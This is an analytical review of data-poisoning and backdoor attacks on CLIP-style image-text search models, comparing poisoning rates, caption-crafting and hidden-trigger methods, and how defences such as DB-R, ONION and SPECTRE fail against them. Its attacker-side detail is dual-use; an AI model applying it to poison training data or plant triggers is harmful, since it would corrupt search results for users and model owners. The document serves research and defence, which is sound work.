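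Poisoning rates below 5% can also work. Zhang and colleagues tried lower rates on another dataset and found that a visible patch on the image already worked well at 0.5%. Their own hidden trigger gained more from higher rates. They suspect that networks memorise a conspicuous mark more easily, in which case an attacker needs more poisoned samples to keep the trigger hidden. More recently, *BadCLIP++* (2026) reported a 99.99% success rate for a stealthy trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. But it reports the success rate alongside ordinary accuracy, not as a Hit@K score, so we can infer little about how many searches the attack would capture.

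The main results differ in almost every respect that could affect the number of pairs needed:

| Attack | Training | Poisoned pairs | Share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep captions to aeroplanes, Flickr-PASCAL | Fine-tuning CLIP | about 50 | 0.03% | MinRank about 6 among 500 pictures |
| Sheep captions to aeroplanes, Flickr-PASCAL | Fine-tuning CLIP | 125 | 0.08% | Hit@10 of 94% among 500 pictures |
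| Boat captions to dogs, COCO | Fine-tuning CLIP | 1,420 | 0.24% | Hit@10 of 52% among 3,900 pictures |
| One photograph to a false class, CC3M | From scratch | 35 per photograph | 0.0035% | 15 of 24 photographs misclassified with borrowed captions, 23 with tailored ones |
| Trigger in a text query, CC3M | From scratch | 50 to 75 | 0.005% to 0.0075% | Hit@5 above 80% |
| Hidden trigger in an image query, IAPR-TC | Supervised retrieval model | at most 1,000 | 5% | Targeted average precision of 68% |

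The last row uses the most unusual measure, targeted average precision. It is calculated over the first 5,000 results and is high only if items with the attacker's label are concentrated near the top, whereas Hit@10 requires only one such item in the first ten. A targeted average precision of 68% could therefore reflect a more complete takeover than a Hit@10 of 94%. Targeted average precision also depends on how common the label is, because a label that applies to much of the gallery will score well even without an attack.

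Gallery size also differs, so sorting the table by percentage would not rank the attacks by efficiency. The most direct comparison is within one study, where the dataset, model and gallery stay the same while the amount of poison changes.

### Choosing pairs that have more effect

Attacks that use the same number of poisoned pairs can completely succeed or fail depending on the target. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) compares two ways of building poisoned samples for a CLIP-style model trained on half a million pairs. Each attack used 500 poisoned pairs, or 0.1%, to try to make the model assign images to a chosen class.

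| Target class | Success with the earlier attack by Carlini and Terzis | Success with CorruptEncoder's samples |
|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 94% | 97.7% |
| Ski mask | 96% | 96.6% |
| Rottweiler | 0% | 57% |
| Komondor (a dog breed) | 0% | 60.9% |
| Lorikeet (a parrot) | 0.1% | 89% |

Better samples made a large difference where the attack had failed and almost none where it already worked. These are classification results, but they are reason to doubt any claim that a given number of pairs "is enough". A researcher who tested only street signs and ski masks would have concluded that 500 pairs were plenty, but after testing only dogs would have concluded that the attack didn't work.

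Yao and colleagues found that selecting suitable existing captions, rather than random ones, raised Hit@1 on CC3M from 72% to 81% for the word trigger and from 64% to 91% for the sentence trigger. Hit@5 for the word trigger hardly changed, because random captions already scored 97%. Selection therefore mattered most for ranking first, which is the hardest position for an attacker to reach.

The choice of concepts also matters. Yang and colleagues suggest that two concepts may be easier to link if they often appear in the same picture. The improvement Zhang and colleagues report for *MP-Nav* suggests that an attacker who chooses concepts and examples well would need fewer pairs, but it does not show how many fewer.

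It is less clear whether an attacker should prefer common or rare targets. In *BadCM*, triggers worked better when the target label was common in the training data, but with false pairings, the very common subject "person" was the hardest target. The kind of attack may explain the difference. A trigger has no established meaning, so the model only has to learn to associate it with the target class, which is easier when that class has many examples. A false pairing has to compete with everything the model has already learned about the target. The scoring may exaggerate the contrast, though, because common labels start with higher targeted average precision.

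## Does it matter whether the attacker alters captions or images?

Neither captions nor images are consistently the better target. In *BadCM*, Zhang and colleagues attacked the same type of search model through text and through images, and found that conspicuous triggers worked better in text and hidden ones in images. On models like CLIP, carefully written captions have produced some of the highest scores, but a later attempt to reproduce them on a stronger model mostly failed.

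Most image attacks on CLIP also involve a false caption, so "text attack" here means that the attacker crafts the words, and "image attack" means that the attacker crafts the pixels.

### Why borrowed captions can get in the way

An attacker who wants a model to mistake a photograph of a dog for a refrigerator can copy refrigerator captions from the web and attach them to the photograph. Yao and colleagues give the example of a caption that describes a girl leaning on an open refrigerator. Training on that pair teaches the model to associate the photograph with girls as well as refrigerators, which doesn't help the attacker. A caption that places the refrigerator in a kitchen between cupboards works better, because kitchens and cupboards already go with refrigerators. On the paper's scale of closeness to the refrigerator class, the first caption scores 75.3 and the second 87.7.

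The background only has to fit the false class, not the photograph. The kitchen caption describes the dog no better than the other caption does.

The first of the method's two stages searches for existing captions with a suitable background. A program deletes different combinations of words from each caption and keeps the remainder that best matches the caption's original picture while having the least to do with the class. For the refrigerator caption, the remainder would describe something like the girl leaning. The program then ranks the captions by how close their remainders are to the class, so those whose remainders describe kitchens rank above those whose remainders describe girls. To represent the class, it averages the embeddings of many stock phrases that contain the class name, because any single phrase could skew the result.

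In the second stage, the attacker generates new captions, since the web often has too few good ones. The attacker takes the embedding of a selected caption, mixes in a little of the embedding of that caption's own picture, and passes the result to a small text generator along with the picture. The generator produces several candidates, and a filter keeps the ones that share the fewest words with each other. The new captions join the pool, and the process repeats. The attacker needs only a public copy of CLIP for all of this, and no access to the model under attack.

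With ordinary text generation, filtering out near-copies raised the number of photographs on which the attack succeeded from 18 to 22 out of 24. A more varied way of generating text raised it to 23. A likely reason is that 35 different sentences have little in common except the class, so the photograph becomes tied to the class rather than to one particular sentence.

The generated captions also read more smoothly than the web captions they imitate. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged 409, compared with 755 for the originals. Much of that gap exists because web captions are messy, but clumsy writing still won't reveal which captions are poisoned.

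### What tailored captions achieved

Yao and colleagues tested three attacks on models they trained from scratch. The first links one photograph to a false class. The other two plant a trigger in text, either a rare word or a whole sentence, so that any query containing it returns pictures of boats.

To plant a trigger, the attacker takes pictures of boats, gives them captions about other things and adds the trigger to each caption. The captions must not mention boats, or the model could link the pictures to the word "boat" instead of to the trigger. Since the captions have nothing else in common, the trigger becomes the best clue that a boat picture belongs with them.

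| Attack | Training data | Measure | Simple captions | Tailored captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | CC3M | Attack success | 62.50% (15 of 24) | 95.83% (23 of 24) |
| One photograph | YFCC | Attack success | 66.67% (16 of 24) | 91.67% (22 of 24) |
| Word trigger | CC3M | Hit@1 | 72.13% | 92.66% |
| Word trigger | YFCC | Hit@1 | 50.47% | 70.62% |
| Sentence trigger | CC3M | Hit@1 | 64.41% | 98.68% |
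| Sentence trigger | YFCC | Hit@1 | 67.04% | 79.10% |

The single-photograph rows give attack success in classification, not Hit@K. In those rows, "simple captions" means the earlier method of Yang and colleagues. In the trigger rows, it means randomly chosen captions with the trigger added.

With only 24 photographs, the gaps could be due to chance. This is unlikely for the gap of eight targets on CC3M, but the gap of six on YFCC is less certain. The trigger results are based on more queries, and the gains are large on both datasets.

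However, those gains are mostly in how often a boat ranks first. On CC3M, the simple word trigger put a boat in the first ten results for 98% of queries, and the simple sentence trigger for 96%. Tailored captions raised both to 100%. On YFCC, they improved Hit@10 by less than three points. An attacker who only needs to reach the first ten results would gain very little from tailoring the captions.

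Without an attack, a boat came first for 0.38% of the queries. The paper reports identical unattacked Hit@1, Hit@5 and Hit@10 scores for the CC3M and YFCC models, although the two differ greatly in quality, so one set was probably copied from the other. This makes little difference when attacks score above 50%, but it makes the YFCC baseline uncertain.

### Choosing captions or writing new ones?

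To see which stage mattered more, Yao and colleagues removed each one in turn. For the single photograph on CC3M, the text and the table of the paper disagree. According to the text, success was 83.33% without the selection stage and 87.50% without the writing stage. The table has these figures the other way round. The difference is a single photograph, 20 successes against 21, so neither version shows that one stage is more useful. (On YFCC, the text and table agree, and success was slightly higher without selection than without writing. This is the same order as in the CC3M table.)

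The results are clearer for the trigger attacks. On CC3M, the word trigger's Hit@1 fell from 92.66% to 81.32% without newly written captions, and to 65.26% without caption selection. The latter is lower than the 72.13% for random captions with no rewriting, so generating variants of badly chosen captions can evidently reduce Hit@1. Selection also mattered more than rewriting for the sentence trigger and for both triggers on YFCC.

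### The same attack on a stronger model

The models in these experiments were weak. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary pictures that a model classifies correctly, was about 32% on CC3M and 9–11% on YFCC. For a rough comparison, *BadCLIP++* reports 59.69% for OpenAI's CLIP with the same type of image encoder, though on a different test.

This could bias the results in either direction. A weak model ranks genuine matches less reliably, so an attacker's pictures can outrank them more easily. But a weak model might also learn the false link more slowly, as the lower scores on YFCC suggest.

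The caption-trigger attack was much less effective when reproduced on a stronger model. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) started from OpenAI's pre-trained weights and followed the original method. Hit@5 was 7.5%, compared with about 99% in the original CC3M experiments. The best Hit@5 they reached after trying a range of poisoning and training settings was 21.5%. In a separate retrieval test, adding the trigger to a query made the target about ten percentage points less likely to rank first.

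The reproduction doesn't refute the original result, because it changed too much at once. It used a different image encoder, and its model had already learned strong associations before it was poisoned, whereas the original models learned everything, including the poison, from scratch. But pre-training alone doesn't make a model immune to false captions, since false pairings did work on pre-trained CLIP in the sheep and aeroplane experiments. For now, the scores above 90% apply to small models trained from scratch, and the only test on a stronger model suggests they don't carry over.

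Xiang and colleagues also built a text attack that did work on the stronger model, but it requires a more powerful attacker. The attacker publishes a model with an altered text encoder, rather than planting captions for others to train on. A query about cars that contains the trigger then behaves like a query about aeroplanes. The target ranked first every time in a fixed set of candidates, and on COCO the trigger raised the target's Hit@1 by 52.5 points. A strong text encoder can therefore contain a trigger, and the difficulty may lie in implanting it through captions alone.

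### Planting a trigger in either medium

Zhang and colleagues designed *BadCM* to work with a trigger in either the query image or the query text. An image trigger lets the attacker control which texts a search returns, and a text trigger does the same for images.

One attack hides the trigger in the parts of a picture and caption that describe the same thing. If a caption mentions two giraffes in a field, a search model has to use the giraffes to match it with the right picture. A faint pattern in the corner might have little influence on the embedding, whereas a change to the giraffes is more likely to affect it. Damaging the genuine signal may also make the model rely on the trigger instead.

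To find these shared parts, the method covers each object in a picture and measures how well the rest of the picture matches the caption. If covering the giraffes sharply weakens the match, they are important. The method does the same for text by masking one word at a time. A public model such as CLIP supplies the similarity scores, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's model.

Images and text require different ways of hiding the trigger. For images, the researchers start with a visible patch and train a network to make faint pixel changes that have a similar effect on the embedding. For text, they start with a caption in which a rare word replaces the important words, then look for ordinary substitutes that move the embedding in the same direction.

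The substitutes are not always synonyms. In one example, an animal in a field becomes a bull in a courtyard, and in another, a skateboard becomes a snowboard. Both altered captions read naturally, but a person who saw one beside its picture could notice the mistake. The image changes are much harder to spot.

### Which side scored higher?

The researchers measured success with targeted mean average precision. With the usual definition, the average precision for one query is

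$$AP=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(k)\,r(k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of results examined, 5,000 in this study. The value $r(k)$ is 1 if result $k$ has the attacker's chosen label and 0 otherwise. $P(k)$ is the share of the first $k$ results with that label, and $R$ is the number of results among the first $K$ with it. Averaging over all queries gives the final score.

Suppose a list of five results contains two of the attacker's items. If they rank first and third, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83. If they rank fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 2, or about 0.33. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of searches succeeded.

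The table compares the hidden triggers with simple visible ones, a patch in the image and a rare word in the text.

| Location of the trigger | Items retrieved | Type of trigger | COCO | IAPR-TC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Texts | Visible | 70.00% | 68.49% |
| Image | Texts | Hidden | 71.62% | 67.59% |
| Text | Images | Visible | 77.50% | 74.98% |
| Text | Images | Hidden | 64.96% | 61.25% |

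On both datasets, the visible trigger scored six to eight points higher in text than in images, while the hidden trigger scored six to seven points higher in images than in text. Hiding the trigger barely lowered the score in images but lowered it by more than 12 points in text. One likely reason is that an attacker can change each of a picture's many thousands of pixels very slightly, whereas a caption has only a few words and replacing any of them is a large change. A rare word, however, is easy for a model to learn because it is identical every time it appears and has almost no other meaning.

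Results on a third dataset, the tagged photo collection NUS-WIDE, support the finding for images. The hidden trigger scored 87.36% and the visible patch 87.06%. The paper has no text-trigger results for this dataset. Poisoning barely affected ordinary searches in any of these tests.

The tables don't give targeted scores for an unpoisoned model, so it's unclear how much of each score is due to the attack. The weakest image trigger scored 41% on COCO, and an unpoisoned model would presumably score no higher. For the label "car", one defence reduced the visible patch's score to 9.79%, which suggests that an unpoisoned model would score about 10% or less on cars. Most of the 70% is therefore probably due to the attack.

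### How much does the hiding place matter?

Placing the trigger in the shared parts of a picture worked only slightly better than placing it in other regions of the same size. On COCO, the score was 71.62% for the shared parts and about 69% for a random or fixed region. Spreading the trigger over the whole picture scored 71.69% but made the changes easier to see, so targeting the shared parts helps more with concealment than with strength.

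The text attack depended more on the quality of the attacker's public model than the image attack did. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a simpler model, the text attack lost about six points and the image attack lost less than two.

The model under attack affected the score more than any of these choices did. On NUS-WIDE, the hidden image trigger scored between 62.77% and 85.67%, depending on the search model and its image network. On any one model, the hidden and visible triggers differed by at most four points.

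Zhang and colleagues also attacked only supervised retrieval models, which, unlike CLIP, learn from category labels as well as from pairs of images and texts. Training pulls items with the same label together, so the attacker adds a trigger to an item and changes its label. CLIP has no such labels, so the attacker has to make the false claim through the caption or the picture. The caption may have to contain both the trigger and the claim, unless the claim is left to the picture, as in the boat experiments. The six-point differences between text and images might therefore not hold for CLIP.

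### Do hidden triggers survive defences?

Zhang and colleagues adapted five defences to their search model and tested them on COCO, with cars as the target. Most removed a visible trigger much more effectively than a hidden one.

| Defence | What it does | Score with visible trigger | Score with hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DB-R | Looks for samples that react strongly to image transformations, then makes the model unlearn them | 9.79% | 72.28% |
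| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that respond little to clean samples | About 50% with 80% of neurons removed | Above 70% with 85% removed |
| Februus | Finds the most influential region of a query image and paints over it | 20.99% | 71.22% |
| ONION | Removes words that make a query read unnaturally | 11.16% | 36.05% |

DB-R failed because its main assumption, that poisoned pictures react more strongly than clean ones to transformations, was wrong for this attack. Pictures with the hidden trigger reacted less. Februus relies on one small, odd region dominating the model's attention, but with the hidden trigger, the model focused on the main objects, as it would for a clean picture.

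The fifth defence, SPECTRE, tries to remove poisoned samples before training. It was almost useless against either trigger at the study's normal poisoning rate of 5%. Given 500 samples, 25 of them poisoned, it removed 45 but caught only four poisoned samples when the trigger was visible and three when it was hidden. Removing 45 at random would have caught about two on average. At a poisoning rate of 40%, SPECTRE reduced the poisoned share of the remaining samples to 25% for the visible trigger. For the hidden trigger, the share rose to 45% because SPECTRE removed clean samples at a higher rate than poisoned ones.

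ONION, the only one of these defences that works on text, reduced the hidden text trigger from 65.17% to 36.05%, while the image defences barely affected the hidden image trigger. This again favours images for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. But text triggers don't have to use unusual wording, and ONION caught only about 3% of samples containing the ordinary-sounding sentence that Yao and colleagues used.

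I read these results as a warning about old defences, not as proof that hidden triggers can't be stopped. The researchers tested their own attack, with only one target label, against defences mostly adapted from image classification. A defence designed for paired images and texts could look for other signs, such as a caption that mentions a bull when the picture doesn't show one.

### When the search engine rounds its embeddings

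Large search systems often use hashing, which turns each embedding into a short string of zeros and ones. These codes take up little space, and a computer can compare them quickly by counting the positions where they differ.

The rounding can make hidden triggers less effective. Suppose a system writes 1 for every positive number and 0 for every negative one, so that the embedding (0.7, −0.4, 0.1, −0.6) becomes 1010. If a trigger shifts each number by up to 0.2, only the third digit can change, because the other numbers are too far from zero to change sign.

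Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Invisible Black-Box Backdoor Attack against Deep Cross-Modal Hashing Retrieval*, describe what they believe is the first backdoor designed for this type of image-text search. Their method creates a different hidden trigger for each sample. To bridge the gap between images and texts, the trigger generator learns from whichever the attacker leaves unchanged, so if the attacker marks images, the texts guide the design of the marks. The attacker develops the trigger on a substitute hashing model, which helps it survive the rounding without knowledge of the real system. The method also disturbs and masks parts of the poisoned samples so that the victim model relies more on the trigger. Wang and colleagues report better attack performance than existing methods on standard datasets.

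*BadCM* gives a rough check on how much hashing protects a model, because one of the models it attacks, DCMH, uses hashing. The hidden image trigger scored 71.38% on DCMH with one image network and 65.10% with another. With both networks, it scored higher on one of the two models without hashing. On the other, it scored lower with the first network and slightly higher with the second. Rounding may weaken an attack but evidently doesn't prevent it.

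*DarkHash* (2025) plants a backdoor in a hashing model without access to the model's training data. It targets image-to-image search, so it doesn't show whether the approach would work for search between images and text.

### Image triggers in CLIP-style search

The evidence on image triggers in CLIP is contradictory. In an additional experiment, Yao and colleagues measured retrieval using the image trigger from Carlini and Terzis. Hit@1 was 79.27%, higher than with either text trigger and random captions on CC3M, but lower than with either text trigger and tailored captions. Combining the image trigger with tailored captions raised Hit@1 to 85.73%. In this one study, tailoring the captions made more difference than whether the trigger was an image or text.

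Xiang and colleagues tested the same image trigger, along with two others, on their stronger CLIP model. All three worked almost perfectly in classification but scored just 0.0001 in image-text retrieval. The test itself may be part of the reason. If someone searches ordinary pictures with an ordinary text query, no image trigger is present to activate the backdoor. A near-zero score in that situation would be little evidence about searches in which a marked picture is present.

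*BadCLIP++* compares attacks after the owner has fine-tuned the model on clean COCO data to remove backdoors. In retrieval, a simple visible patch had a first-place success rate of 0.40%, and most other attacks were below 2%. The older BadCLIP attack still reached 58.90%, and the BadCLIP++ attack reached 96.62%. Image triggers can therefore control retrieval on a strong model, at least when the attacker optimises them for CLIP.

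BadCLIP++ alters the caption as well as the image. It adds a mark resembling a QR code to the picture and inserts a phrase about the target into the original caption. The rest of the caption still describes the picture, which makes the false pair less suspicious. The attacker may also control how the model trains, which a person posting pictures on the web can't do. These retrieval scores were measured after an attempted repair, so the other attacks' low scores don't show that they failed before it.

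Image attacks without a trigger look weaker. Yao and colleagues also tried an existing method that changes a picture's pixels to give it features of another class. It succeeded in 27.45% of cases, or 35.19% when combined with tailored captions. The false captions for single photographs reached 95.83% on the same kind of measure. It seems much easier to give one photograph a false meaning by changing its caption than by changing its pixels.

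*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports a much higher score for an image trigger, with 93.1% attack success on a CLIP model trained from scratch. But the model's ordinary accuracy was only 16.2%, and the test was again classification. Like the caption experiments, it doesn't show how the attack would perform on stronger models or in real searches.

### Choosing a side in practice

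In models that generate text or images, text triggers are often more effective than image triggers. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images and found that text triggers alone succeeded much more often than image triggers alone. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) found that when image generators had triggers planted in both text and images, the text trigger accounted for nearly all of the attack's success.

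This applies only partly to retrieval. A generative model often receives an image and a text together, so it can rely on the easier trigger and ignore the other. A search engine user usually submits only one of them. If the query is a photograph, it can't contain a word trigger, even one the model would have learned easily.

For an attacker, the more practical question is therefore who will supply the trigger. A text trigger works only if it gets into someone's query, which is easy if the attacker does the searching or controls software that adds words to queries. Ordinary users are unlikely to type a rare nonsense word. More of them would type a common phrase, but it would also appear in more clean training captions, which could weaken the false link. With an image trigger, the attacker can place the marked picture in the gallery. If the backdoor ties the mark to boats, people who search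 for boats in ordinary words could see that picture. An attacker who wants to redirect ordinary searches without adding anything to the query or gallery needs false pairings like the sheep and aeroplane ones, which require no crafted captions or pixels.

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor through one modality, text or images, and activate it through the other. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes 13 models that answer questions about images. The researchers planted a backdoor in each using only text and left the image-processing part unchanged. They could then activate it through the image side, and in several cases this worked better than the original text trigger.

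## Why does damage to one encoder change results for the other, and which is hit harder?

A search ranks items by the angle between two embeddings, one from each encoder. Changing the direction of either embedding changes the angle, so a poisoned text encoder can make searches for sheep return pictures of aeroplanes even if the image encoder is unchanged. False pairs usually change both encoders, because contrastive training moves the embeddings of the photograph and the caption towards each other. It is unclear which encoder is damaged more. Yang and colleagues measured this, but they draw opposite conclusions in their main text and appendix.

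### How a false pair pulls on both sides

The pull follows from the contrastive loss given earlier. Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the embeddings of image $i$ and text $i$, both of length 1, so that their cosine similarity is $s_{ii}=u_i\cdot v_i$. Let $p_i$ be the probability of matching image $i$ to its own text, and $r_i$ the probability of matching text $i$ to its own image. Taking the logarithm of $p_i$ turns the fraction in the loss into a difference:

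$$\log p_i=\frac{s_{ii}}{\tau}-\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}$$

Its derivative shows how much the loss improves when the pair becomes slightly more similar:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_i}{\partial s_{ii}}=\frac{1}{\tau}\left(1-\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}\right)=\frac{1-p_i}{\tau}$$

The same steps give $(1-r_i)/\tau$ for the text. Because $s_{ii}$ is a dot product, the image embedding can raise it fastest by moving in the direction of $v_i$, and the text embedding by moving in the direction of $u_i$. The pulls are therefore

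$$\text{on image } i:\; w_i v_i,\qquad \text{on text } i:\; w_i u_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{(1-p_i)+(1-r_i)}{2N\tau}$$

Both pulls have the same weight, $w_i$. Training also pushes each image away from the other texts in the batch, most strongly from those the model is most likely to confuse with the right one.

Only the part of a pull perpendicular to an embedding can turn it. If the angle between the image and text embeddings is $\theta$, that part has length $w_i\sin\theta$ for both, so the attraction affects them equally. If one encoder changes more than the other, the cause must be the pushes or the encoders themselves, since the same pull may move one encoder's output farther than the other's.

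### Why false pairs get so much weight

Suppose one pair in a batch of 128, the batch size Yang and colleagues used, joins a photograph of an aeroplane to a caption about sheep. If the model rates all 128 captions as equally good matches for the photograph, it gives the sheep caption a probability of 1/128, so the factor $1-p_i$ is 0.992, close to its maximum. For a genuine pair that the model already matches with 99% probability, the factor is 0.01.

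A low temperature makes the contrast sharper. If each image has only one rival caption and the temperature is 0.01, an image whose own caption leads by 0.05 in similarity has a factor of 0.007, and one whose own caption trails by 0.05 has a factor of 0.993, nearly 150 times as large. At a temperature of 0.07, the second factor would be only twice the first.

*Robust Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views* (Chuang, Hjelm and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem. The usual loss gives the most weight to pairs that score badly. That speeds up learning when the data are clean, but false pairs also tend to score badly. The researchers propose an adjustable loss that, at one extreme, gives more weight to pairs that already score well. This reduces the influence of false pairs, but also of genuine pairs that score badly.

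Training sets contain many accidental mismatches, and training pulls the image and text in these pairs together strongly too. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a large video-text dataset in which more than half of the pairs don't match properly. Such errors can be less harmful than an attack because they pull in many different directions and partly cancel out, while an attacker's 125 pairs all pull sheep captions and aeroplane photographs together.

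The pull weakens as the model learns the false pair, since $p_i$ rises and $1-p_i$ falls. This fits the finding that the attack works after one or two epochs and gains little from further training.

### How the shift spreads to new captions and photographs

Training doesn't move embeddings directly. It changes an encoder's weights, and the encoder uses those weights for every input.

A very simple encoder shows the effect. Suppose it multiplies a list of input features $x$ by a table of weights $W$, so the embedding is $Wx$. To move that embedding in direction $g$, a training step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta\,g\,x^{\top}$ to the table. For a different input $x'$, the embedding then moves by

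$$\eta\,g\,x^{\top}x'=\eta\,(x\cdot x')\,g$$

The new input's embedding moves in the same direction as the training input's, by an amount that depends on how much their features overlap. If both feature lists have length 1, an overlap of 0.8 moves the new embedding 80% as far, and an overlap of 0.05 moves it 5% as far. Real encoders have many layers and a more complicated kind of overlap, but small training steps work in much the same way. Training on a poisoned caption about two sheep on grass therefore also shifts the embedding of an unseen caption about a lamb in a meadow, but has little effect on one about a bus. The embeddings of unseen aeroplane images shift in the same way in the image encoder.

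*Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (2023) proves that, for encoders of this simple type, contrastive training amounts to a singular value decomposition of one table, which records how strongly each image feature goes with each text feature. The decomposition splits the table into pairs of matching directions, one for images and one for texts. Both encoders come from this table, so both can change when false pairs raise the entries that link aeroplane features with sheep words.

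### A toy case with ten-degree turns

In a simple example, a sheep caption and a sheep photograph are both at 0 degrees, and an aeroplane caption and an aeroplane photograph are both at 90 degrees, so the sheep caption has a similarity of 0 to the aeroplane photograph. A false pair then turns the sheep caption, the aeroplane photograph or both by 10 degrees towards the other.

| What turns | Sheep caption and aeroplane photo | Sheep caption and sheep photo | Aeroplane caption and aeroplane photo |
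|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sheep caption | 0.17 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Aeroplane photo | 0.17 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If both embeddings turn, the angle between them falls to 70 degrees and their cosine similarity is 0.34. If one encoder is frozen, meaning its weights can't change, the angle is 80 degrees and the similarity is 0.17. Either way, the false match improves and the genuine matches lose almost no similarity. In the sheep and aeroplane experiments, the attack likewise succeeded while ordinary search stayed about as good as before.

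A site that trains only its text encoder can keep its stored image embeddings, because the image encoder has not changed. If the training data is poisoned, searches for sheep would still start to return aeroplanes, and checking the image encoder would not reveal the problem.

### Why a few degrees can be enough

In the toy case, the sheep photograph still scores far higher than the aeroplane, 0.98 to 0.34. Margins in real systems are much narrower. In the Flickr-PASCAL data, genuine pairs typically have a similarity of about 0.25 and false pairs about 0.15. These correspond to angles of 75.5 and 81.4 degrees, so turning each side by three degrees would make a typical false pair look like a typical genuine one.

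Even genuine pairs score low, partly because CLIP places image and text embeddings in separate regions of their shared space. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed this separation and named it the modality gap. For 5,000 captioned COCO images, the average image embedding was 0.82 away from the average text embedding, in a space where individual embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1.

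It might seem that a false pair has to bridge this gap. It doesn't, because a text query competes only for images, and every image lies on the far side. A simplified model from Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, makes this precise. It gives every image embedding an extra coordinate $\gamma$ and every text embedding an extra coordinate $-\gamma$, and shrinks the rest so that the lengths remain 1. If $c$ is the similarity between the remaining parts, the full similarity is

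$$s=(1-\gamma^2)\,c-\gamma^2$$

If the whole gap of 0.82 lies in the extra coordinate, $\gamma$ is 0.41. Every similarity then shrinks by 17% and drops by a further 0.17, so values of 0.50 and 0.38 become about 0.25 and 0.15. The result of a search depends on whether the aeroplane scores higher than the other images, and this order doesn't change, so in this model the gap neither protects a search nor makes it easier to poison.

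### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to the encoders' random starting weights as well as to training. Each untrained encoder's outputs fall in a narrow cone, and encoders with different starting weights have different cones. When the researchers removed almost all of the initial gap, training widened it again, from 0.04 to 0.75.

A gap between two encoders' outputs can form even when both are trained on the same kind of data. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trained two encoders with identical designs and starting weights on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' outputs were 0.75 apart, and a simple classifier could always identify which encoder had produced an embedding. At 0.09, the distance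 was only 0.07. The researchers attribute the gap to the loss itself when the encoders share no weights and the temperature is low. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also attributes it to contrastive training, because a gap remained after its experiment had removed the other suspected causes. Researchers still don't agree on an explanation, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several other possible causes, including too little training and biased information in the training data.

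Mismatched pairs may contribute to the gap between images and texts. Liang and colleagues simulated six pairs, including two in which each image was closer to the other's text. At a low temperature, moving the images and texts together raised the loss, but not after the researchers corrected the mismatch. Yaras and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, mismatches widen the gap early in training. They also started CLIP models from 100 sets of random weights, and the gap grew within ten steps every time.

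A poisoned pair is a mismatch until the model learns it, so poisoning could widen the gap. But at a poisoning rate of 0.08%, the effect is probably tiny compared with that of ordinary errors and difficult captions. Yang and colleagues don't report the gap in their poisoned models.

Closing the gap might not stop an attack either. After ordinary fine-tuning on COCO, Mager and colleagues measured a gap of 0.88. A modified loss cut it to between 0.05 and 0.12, but the share of searches that ranked the correct item first changed by less than one percentage point in both search directions. Yaras and colleagues found better retrieval with smaller gaps in models trained from scratch on COCO, but their methods also changed the temperature or mixed image and text embeddings during training, which could have helped in other ways. Neither study tested poisoned data.

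### What happens when one encoder can't change?

Yang and colleagues repeated their class-to-class attack with one encoder frozen. Their results confirm that the attack needs only one trainable encoder.

| Test | Encoders trained | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr-PASCAL, main run | Both | 0.280 | 0.864 | 0.936 | 2.2 |
| | Image only | 0.200 | 0.856 | 0.920 | 3.0 |
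| | Text only | 0.256 | 0.792 | 0.912 | 3.5 |
| | Neither | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 47.9 |
| Flickr-PASCAL, average of five runs | Both | 0.208 | 0.861 | 0.958 | 2.4 |
| | Image only | 0.130 | 0.834 | 0.955 | 2.8 |
| | Text only | 0.251 | 0.754 | 0.883 | 3.8 |
| | Neither | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.019 | 83.6 |
| COCO, one run | Both | 0.012 | 0.212 | 0.516 | 15.3 |
| | Image only | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.460 | 17.6 |
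| | Text only | 0.032 | 0.280 | 0.500 | 23.2 |
| | Neither | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.140 | 126.7 |

In the main Flickr-PASCAL run, training both encoders moved the highest-ranked aeroplane up by about 46 places. Training the image encoder alone produced 98% of that rise, and training the text encoder alone produced 97%. On COCO, the figures were 98% and 93%. Fine-tuning only one encoder, perhaps to save computing power, therefore gives almost no protection.

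Freezing one encoder need not halve the damage, because the trainable encoder can make up much of the difference. In real training, the false pair keeps a low probability while one side stays still, so the pull on the other side stays strong for longer. The toy case does not show this effect because it covers only one equal turn on each side.

When both encoders are frozen, the model gets no training, so it should give the same result every time on the same test. But MinRank was 47.9 in the main run and averaged 83.6 over the five repeats, with a standard deviation of 20. The repeats may have used different halves of PASCAL for testing, though the paper doesn't mention this. The discrepancy makes the unpoisoned baseline less certain, but it is far too small to account for the effect of the attack, which brought MinRank below 4 in every version on Flickr-PASCAL.

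### Why more first places can go with a worse average

Training only the text encoder put an aeroplane first more often than training only the image encoder, but gave a worse MinRank, the average rank of the best-placed aeroplane. A few poor rankings can cause this by raising the average. If the best aeroplane ranks 1st, 1st, 1st and 13th in four searches, Hit@1 is 75% and the average rank is 4. If it ranks 3rd every time, Hit@1 is zero but the average rank is 3.

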